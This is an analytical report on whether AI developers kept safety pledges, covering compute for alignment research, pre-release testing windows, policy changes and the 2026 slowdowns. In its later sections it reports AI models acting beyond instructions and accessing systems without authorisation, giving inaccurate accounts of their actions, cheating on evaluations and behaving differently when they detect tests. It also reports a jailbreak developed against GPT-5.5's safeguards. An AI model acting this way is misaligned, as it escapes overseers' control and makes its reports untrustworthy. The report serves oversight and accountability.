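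If all safety work counts, OpenAI could meet the smaller versions of the pledge without doing any superintelligence research. In August 2026 the company introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the system covered work using 170,000 H100 equivalents, a tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, the monitoring would need another 34,000, which is more than the 20,000 in the previous example. The monitoring may be valuable, but it has a different purpose from the research OpenAI announced in 2023.

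### What would have made the pledge checkable

OpenAI could have avoided most of this confusion by specifying five things:

- Base: the capacity from which it would calculate the 20%, with a date, and whether this included chips it had ordered but not yet received.
- Period: the start and end dates, with a minimum for each quarter. A four-year total would let the company postpone nearly all the work.
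- Recipient: the Superalignment team, all research on superintelligence alignment, or all safety work, with rules for what counts if the company reorganises.
- Unit: a measure of computing that accounts for the speed of the chips, such as H100-equivalent hours.
- Record: a regular account of how much computing power the recipient requested, received and used, which an auditor could compare with the company's computing logs.

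For example, OpenAI could have promised superintelligence alignment researchers at least 44 million H100-equivalent hours per quarter until July 2027, which is roughly what 20,000 H100s provide running continuously. If the company worried about revealing its total capacity to competitors, it could have shown the number only to an auditor.

### Why diversion fits best

Of the three explanations for an unkept promise, a decision to use the capacity elsewhere fits the reported facts best. OpenAI promised a share of computing power it said it had already secured. Late chip deliveries might have delayed part of the team's share, but they alone would not explain an allocation as low as 1% or 2% of the computing power the company had. The team asked for more, and according to Kahn's sources, people with authority refused.

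OpenAI had competing uses for the chips. Friar calls computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" and believes that more would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Giving the team its share would therefore have had a commercial cost. But buying more chips might not have solved the team's problem, because OpenAI's leaders were turning down the team's requests even while the company was expanding rapidly.

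Management might also have doubted that 25 people could make good use of so much computing power. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023, 20% would have given each of them about 800 H100 equivalents, while 1% to 2% would have given each 40 to 80. The rejected requests suggest that the team could have used more than it got, even if it was not ready for the full 20%.

The lack of a known method for controlling superintelligence cannot explain why the researchers did not receive the chips.

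Anonymous testimony can support much of this account. Kahn's sources agreed that the team's allocation was never close to 20% of the July 2023 level, and public statements by Leike and Saunders are consistent with their accounts. The sources may have resented the company, and because the team was small, they may have influenced one another. But they had reasons to stay silent. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their OpenAI shares under agreements that barred former employees from criticising the company.

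The evidence for the exact percentage is weaker. The New Yorker's figure may come from some of the same people who spoke to Kahn, so it may not be independent confirmation. Tech Brew's summary is also unclear about whether the 1% to 2% is a share of the 2023 level or of OpenAI's total at the time, and whether it measures the number of chips or their computing power.

It is therefore very likely that the Superalignment team received much less than 20% and that OpenAI's leaders chose to use the computing power elsewhere. The testimony cannot show where it went, or whether OpenAI has since given other safety work enough computing power to meet its broader version of the pledge.

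## How long do testers have with a model before its release?

Outsiders can check testing time more easily than computing power because some developers and evaluators publish the dates. In those published cases, outside testers usually had between three working days and three weeks with a new frontier model. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations.

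The table converts each reported period into business days and divides by 20. The result is the coverage ratio for an evaluation that needs 20 business days, assuming the number of testers stays the same.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time | Business days (approx.) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 0.25 |
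| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week | 5 | 0.25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11–15 | 0.55–0.75 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | about a week | 5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 | 0.3 |
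| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | 0.3 |

The figures for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from the developers' system cards. Most of the others are quotations collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Its author, miclchen, compiled them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so errors are more likely in those rows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the time for Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in one place and one week in another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received that model on September 22, and Anthropic released it on September 29.

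A test with a low ratio may still have been adequate. AISI's tests of the two Opus models in the table covered one narrow group of behaviours, which may take less than four weeks to examine. But 20 days is not excessive for a full evaluation. AISI plans on two to four weeks for automated tests followed by manual elicitation. miclchen notes that, under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days.

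The table may not be typical of the industry, because developers often disclose that outsiders tested a model but not for how long. It also ends in April 2026, so it doesn't cover that autumn's models, such as GPT-6 Astra, for which AISI published test results in September.

### Access time and working time

Testers may have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the release on August 7. METR spent three of those four weeks on its evaluation and shared preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. To get 20 business days of testing and still have time to respond to the findings, a developer has to hand over the model more than 20 business days before release.

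For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. Different ways of counting days may also explain this difference, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

Staff can spend much less time testing a model than either figure suggests. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Three of its experts, all with PhDs, spent about 22 hours in total talking to the models, or about seven hours each. Much more of the testing was automated. Eight days were enough for SecureBio to run its main virology test, which has 322 questions, at least ten times.

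By contrast, miclchen lists more than 70 experts from Microsoft who spent several weeks attacking GPT-5. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its red team was not independent, but it had far more people. To compare how much work went into two evaluations, an outsider would need to know how many testers each had and how many hours they worked, as well as the dates.

### Early checkpoints

Outsiders often test a slightly different version of a model from the one the public gets. AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on November 13, and Anthropic released the model on November 24. In Anthropic's own tests, the released version refused fewer harmless requests than the early one and mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected that AISI would have reached the same conclusion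 about the released version.

AISI later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the released version. SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released GPT-5.5, which differed slightly from the checkpoints it had examined. Such follow-up checks make early testing much more useful, but a rerun after release cannot affect the decision to release the model.

Slow experiments have to use earlier versions of a model even when the developer runs them. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran its biological red-teaming and its trials with human volunteers on an earlier snapshot because they took longer than automated tests. It then compared the snapshot with the released model on automated tests and concluded that the two performed equally well. Relying on this comparison is reasonable if the automated tests measure the same abilities as the human trials, but it can't show whether people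 would get more help from the final version in a long experiment.

A crowded release schedule can produce the same result. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who said that the danger tests for o1 in 2024 used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon said this happened because rapid progress required the company to write more system cards. Roon also argued that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to measure its abilities precisely. However, a checkpoint that follows instructions badly may fail dangerous tasks that the released model could complete, which would make the certification less reliable.

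### The Financial Times report on o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said testing had lasted six months for GPT-4, but testers had only days for o3. People involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked sufficient resources. They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

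The Financial Times also questioned whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to train its models further on specialised material and test whether they could then help someone make a biological weapon. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after further training but gave no comparable results for newer models.

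A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. The company replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final versions and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, believed that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company pointed out that no standard required further training, and said it followed best practices and documented them openly.

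The comparison between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, but it did not say how long any of them had access. The six months may therefore be the length of the whole testing programme, while the "days" for o3 are the time individual testers got. METR had at least 15 days with o3. Still, six months of testing allows time to find a problem, fix it and test again, even if no single expert works throughout.

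The automation OpenAI cited explains how it could run standard tests faster, but not why it had published no results from further training for the newer models. It probably had a method, because it had already trained GPT-4o in this way and later did the same with gpt-oss. It may instead have lacked the people and computing power, or chosen to use them for something else. The competitive pressure the sources described suggests that the lack of time, at least, was a choice, since OpenAI set the release date. Their complaint about insufficient resources fits either explanation.

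### Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, which left Apollo at most eight full business days to test it. Apollo's testing period was shorter than the gap between the dates, according to miclchen.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no examples of extreme misbehaviour. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, according to a summary that Apollo wrote jointly with Anthropic. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Apollo thought it would need substantial new experiments to learn much about how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test, and that these would take significant time to develop. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its tests as evidence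 either way.

AISI had only three working days with an early version of the same model but produced detailed results. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company and found no case of it. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for its predecessors.

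Although Opus 4.6 rarely made such remarks, it could often recognize a test when asked. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that the model might act differently in real use, that sabotage might be too rare to appear in the tests, and that the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

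AISI could work quickly partly because it had already developed much of its method. It had tested Opus 4.5 for the same behaviour in November and had built software that made the scenarios resemble real coding work. Apollo, by contrast, concluded that its existing tests were no longer informative enough and that it needed new ones. A short window is therefore much less of a problem for a tester repeating an existing test on a new model than for one who discovers that they need a new test.

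Apollo lacked both time and a proven method. Nobody could be sure that further experiments would overcome the model's awareness of being tested, but Apollo evidently thought they were worth trying if it had the time. Anthropic could have delayed the release to give Apollo that time. Instead it relied on its own tests and AISI's, published Apollo's refusal, and said it was still interested in working with Apollo on the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the refusal, because a system card that simply listed Apollo among the testers would have been misleading.

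Some outside review came after release. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. The first version it examined was dated February 11, six days after the model's release, and Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3. METR saw an unredacted copy, so its review may have been better informed than a rushed one before the launch. The review could help Anthropic correct its reasoning about a model already in use, but it came too late to inform the decision to release it.

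### The unverified safeguards of GPT-5.5

For GPT-5.5, the problem was in the last step of red-teaming, when testers attack again after the developer has made fixes. OpenAI gave AISI a near-final version of the model and another that refused fewer requests. AISI measured the model's hacking ability and attacked the safeguards meant to stop the public from misusing it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks with five tries at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. AISI cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and that the result applied to small, poorly protected networks.

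AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests. It succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response, but the version it sent back to AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

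OpenAI released the model anyway. It had also hired outside red-teamers, and it says the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had found and confirmed. This is useful evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because safeguards that block every known technique can still fail against a new one. Nearly 200 partners also tried the model before release, according to OpenAI (2026), but their feedback on real uses can't replace testing by experts who are trying to break the model.

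Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. The safeguards mattered more than usual because OpenAI was offering the model to the general public, while Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, which had similar hacking ability. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The repairs might have worked, and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

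The configuration mistake left a gap in the testing because OpenAI released the model before anyone had corrected the mistake and repeated the test, though the mistake itself was not a shortage of testers or time. The first attack took six hours to develop, so AISI could probably have tried it again within a day or two of receiving a working version. A search for new jailbreaks would have taken longer. Either way, OpenAI would have had to delay the release of a finished model, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it to.

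### What a short window removes

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers who have one to three weeks with a model can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can try basic prompts, standard attacks and public tests, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or build special tools for the model. They may not even have time to repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

Testers need time to repeat failed tasks because a failure is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, a tool may have broken, or the instructions may have been unclear. To find out, a tester has to read the record of the attempt, repair the setup and run the task again. After six days with o1-preview in 2024, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Testers also need to check successes, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating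 in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Testers also elicit less of a model's ability when they limit how long it can work. AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at AISI's smaller hacking tasks and 100 million for its simulated networks. OpenAI reports that the model's performance was still improving at both limits. A team with less time or a smaller budget might set lower limits and wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do a task.

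Cutting repeat runs makes rare successes easy to miss. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack 10% of the time, the rate AISI observed for GPT-5.5. The probability that it fails all n independent attempts is 0.9^n. Testers who run three attempts would see no success 73% of the time. With ten attempts they would still miss the ability 35% of the time, and they would need about 30 to reduce that to 4%. If each attempt takes a day and testers can run only a few at once, 30 attempts will not fit into a week.

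Repeating the same tasks cannot remove all the uncertainty. AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on expert-level tasks had margins of error of 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, so the ranges overlapped. To halve such a margin, testers generally need about four times as many independent tasks, and an expert has to write each one. Experts can write the tasks before the model arrives, so a shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle here than a short testing window. Planning runs better can also help. AISI has released a tool that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power for results that are still uncertain.

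Some omissions have little to do with how long testers have. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its assessment left out most of the risk that an AI model would sabotage its developer, a risk it had assessed for GPT-5. METR explained that it had become harder to decide what such an assessment should cover, and that a convincing one might require much closer cooperation with OpenAI. More time with the model might not have solved either problem.

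METR also tried to keep the results of that evaluation valid for longer. It estimated the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months and assessed whether those abilities would be dangerous. With such a forecast, testers don't have to start again with every release unless a model improves faster than expected, which they may discover only when their next short testing period begins.

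### The complaints of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The testers were anonymous and did not name models, so nobody can match their accounts with the dates in the table. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three during 2025 and then fell to two, so the table does not show a steady decline. The clearest drop is in AISI's tests of Claude models, from eight days to three working days, though it is unclear whether Anthropic or AISI set the shorter limit.

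Testers who share a connection to a model can have less usable time than their access period suggests. Suppose five testers share a connection that allows 500 million tokens a day. Each gets 100 million a day, enough for one attempt at AISI's token limit for simulated networks. Ten attempts would take ten days, so a tester with eight days of access could not finish them even if its staff worked on nothing else. The developer could fix this in an afternoon by raising the connection's limit, if it was willing to spare the computing power.

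Testers also told Axios that large evaluations were becoming too expensive because they used so much computing power. A team that can pay for more parallel runs will finish sooner, but money saves less time when a test needs secret information about software flaws. After the head of EquiStamp brought up the cost of buying such information, one frontier developer suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That might save money, but it would mean testing a potentially dangerous ability on other people's systems.

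Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks testers get little time and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary and they have to stay on good terms with the companies. If so, more staff at the testing organisations would do little to lengthen the testing period.

### Would longer windows help?

Some developers report giving testers more time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, asked companies for the longest period that any outside tester had continuous access before a release. The reported period was between two and three weeks for GPT-5, between three and five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI. xAI's period exceeds the 20 business days (four weeks) in the EU code, and Google's may too.

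These figures show that longer testing periods are possible, but they are weak evidence of usual practice. Each is a maximum, so other testers may have had much less time. The figures for Google and xAI come from the companies' survey answers, and neither company named its testers, so outsiders cannot check the figures with them. Access also differed, as Google switched off the safety filters for its testers, while xAI provided a version without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Five weeks with a model that keeps refusing may reveal less about its abilities than two weeks with one that does not. Both companies also limited how many requests testers could make.

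A stronger objection to a long window is that testers who start four weeks before a release may examine a version too different from the final one. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change considerably in those 20 business days. Longer evaluations may also delay the release, and they take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise access and answer questions.

Testers work with outdated checkpoints partly because of the schedule. If the developer stops changing the model and then waits four weeks, testers can spend the whole period on the final version, but the release comes later. The developer could shorten this delay by giving testers an early checkpoint for preparation and elicitation, then reserving several days for them to repeat the most important tests on the final model and its safeguards. AISI's later confirmation of its Opus 4.6 findings suggests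 that comparing the two versions in this way is practical. The developer would have to keep those days free even if training or repairs ran late.

Other critics think testing shouldn't be concentrated in the period before a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims could already cause damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing, which lends some support to this argument. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its employees were already using GPT-5 before outsiders finished testing it, while xAI said its outside tests had ended before many of its own employees were using its model.

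Testing during training would give evaluators more time to notice problems and develop new experiments. It would also give them more checkpoints to examine, which could increase the demand for skilled staff. Chan told Axios that earlier testing would help but would not solve the problem of containing a model much smarter than its testers. It also could not replace a check of the finished product. OpenAI made its last changes to the safeguards of GPT-5.5 after AISI had broken an earlier version, so testing during training could not have shown whether those changes worked.

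## What do developers do when their own safety work falls behind?

Between 2024 and 2026, developers whose safety work fell behind finished it late, released the model without it, changed the promise or slowed down. Few of these cases clearly involved a staff shortage. More often, the developer chose to go ahead, or nobody had a reliable way to do what it had promised.

### Finishing late

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, a year after publishing the first version. It found four lapses, all of which it thought posed minimal risk.

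The policy required a round of evaluations every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It said the delay let its teams improve their elicitation. Three months is about 91 days, so if the work filled the whole interval, the coverage ratio was 91 ÷ 94, or 0.97. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation, which would raise the ratio to about 1.9. It fixed a small but real shortage of calendar time by promising less frequent evaluations, so a model could go twice as long between scheduled tests.

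Some of the evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic's examples were best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Both were well known by 2024. Anthropic concluded that it had to track its compliance better, which suggests that the omission was an oversight. It did not blame a lack of people or computing power.

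Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Yet earlier that year, its teams had informally estimated a roughly 30% chance that, with three more months of elicitation, a Claude 3 model would pass at least one early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Weak elicitation could therefore change whether a model is found to pass a threshold.

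More staff would not have fixed the third lapse. Anthropic's tests had to give warning while a model was still short of a dangerous level by a sixfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms). In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin. It had no technique for predicting the margin confidently, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

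The last lapse was mostly in the paperwork. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better but had not updated the policy to match.

Anthropic gave a reason for each lapse, so readers can tell whether the company lacked the time or a method to do the work. They still have to trust that its list of lapses is complete.

### Releasing without the promised work or document

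Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it for weeks, and the first version lacked detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Google had agreed in the White House commitments to publish a report on each significant release. It told TechCrunch at the time that it considered the model experimental and had already tested it. If it had done the testing, only the report was late. Writing a report takes much less work than testing a model, and a company of Google's size presumably had the staff to do it. Google more likely decided that it could release an experimental model without a report, even though the public was already using it.

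A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

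A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this model. If Google ran the further evaluations before launch, it had enough capacity but hadn't published the results. If it ran them only after the questions began, it had released the model without the promised work.

xAI met its February 2025 deadline for a safety framework with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and finished a fuller version in August. Gallagher reports no explanation for the delay. A young company may have had few people who could write such a policy, but there is no staffing evidence to support that.

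xAI's next step is easier to explain. Its new framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company had run the promised test and had a clear result, so it lacked neither capacity nor a method. It argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger may be greater in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

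OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also released in February 2026, was its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, though it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear.

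OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that kind of independence. On its reading, it could skip the safeguards for as long as nobody had a good test. But OpenAI still chose how to handle the uncertainty, and six months later it made the opposite choice with Astra, when it tightened security because it could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

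Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each level. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released the model without keeping its promise to define ASL-4.

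An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also disputed that the company could change its policy at any time, since the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep itself accountable. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had originally also promised "warning sign evaluations", detailed tests that would show a model approaching that level, and that these were still missing.

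Anthropic therefore broke the promise as it stood in 2023, but not the version in force when it released the model. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but had not mentioned it on the main page of its version history.

Anthropic made two further changes shortly before the release. On March 31, 2025, it promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards, which requires less advance work than defining the next level. On May 14, about a week before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

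Anthropic called the second change minor, but it reduced the security work the company had to finish before launching its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic may have run out of time to meet the broader standard, or its engineers may have discovered while building the protections that the old requirement was unrealistic. The timing fits both explanations, and only internal records could show which is correct.

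The ASL-4 tests may be missing because nobody knew how to design them when Anthropic promised them in 2023. In the July 2026 version of its policy, the company writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The explanation holds only if this was also true in 2023.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the promise in earlier versions to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did.

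The company's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

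Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company calls "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress toward them. A Risk Report assesses the danger from its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

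Several amendments followed. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months, took effect on July 8. Anthropic's policy page later carried a date of August 14, according to ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), so the policy may have changed again. Anyone checking a particular release has to find out which version applied on that day.

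OpenAI loosened its safety framework because of competition. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Its earlier limit was "medium risk".

### Honest correction or retreat?

Anthropic had good grounds for changing at least part of its policy. Two weeks before version 3.0, it wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was becoming more subjective than it liked. Holden Karnofsky described pressure to find that models lack dangerous abilities, and subjective findings are more vulnerable to it. Removing the automatic pause may therefore make the evaluations more honest. The new policy also adds the work of producing regular Risk Reports, some with outside review.

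However, the pause had a purpose that the new documents serve less well. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one of the original goals was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on reducing risks. If a company cannot train its next model until the safeguards are ready, everyone who wants that model has a reason to staff the work on safeguards. Missing a roadmap goal causes the company some embarrassment but does not delay a product.

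Anthropic hopes the roadmap will provide similar pressure. Whether it does depends on how demanding the goals are. In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A company can launch a project long before anyone knows whether it will work. To its credit, Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for those projects.

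An honest correction fixes the faulty part of a promise and keeps the rest. Anthropic's trigger for pausing was faulty because the company could no longer reliably measure whether a model had crossed the line. It could have kept the duty to pause and changed the trigger, for example by requiring a pause until an outside reviewer had finished examining the safeguards. Instead it removed the duty, citing mainly its competitors' likely behaviour. With Version 3, Anthropic therefore corrected a measurement problem but also chose to retreat from a binding promise, since it did not claim that it lacked staff for the old safeguards.

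The later record is better than critics might have expected, because Anthropic did hold back its own work before the year was over.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced several delays between July and November.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI | Internal access to a long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed |
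| August 7 | OpenAI | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | It could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Some training and new product features | Unauthorised actions by Claude models |
| Week of September 21 | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Need for additional safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
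| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Security, alignment and misuse filters below its standard |

The July pause is the clearest case of a missing method. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict everything a model will do. More evaluators running the old tests would probably have missed the same failures.

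OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over a specific risk, the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 19 business days after the announcement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the critical level. OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and had strengthened its protections against misuse.

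OpenAI apparently had or found enough people to strengthen and test the safeguards within those four weeks. It is less clear whether the company fully kept its promise. Its framework calls for a halt at the critical level, but OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release". A partial delay could satisfy the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards before the remaining work continued. OpenAI also decided for itself that the finished safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

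### OpenAI's halted release

OpenAI held back its next model for a different reason. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra could act beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. She added that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment".

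News organisations disagreed about how final the decision was. IANS called it a cancellation, while the Associated Press called it a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said only that the company had chosen not to release the model.

In this case OpenAI's safety work did what the company had promised. OpenAI tested the model before release, found a problem and acted on it. It lacked a model that behaved well enough, and perhaps a dependable way to train one. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

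Outside researchers welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than OpenAI to check such judgements. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he also warned against simply training the model to do better on the tests that had exposed the problem, which might leave the cause in place. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

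### Anthropic's transfers of staff

Anthropic's August slowdown is the best evidence that a developer can find more staff for safety work when it wants to. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also gave pretraining researchers security and safeguards work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

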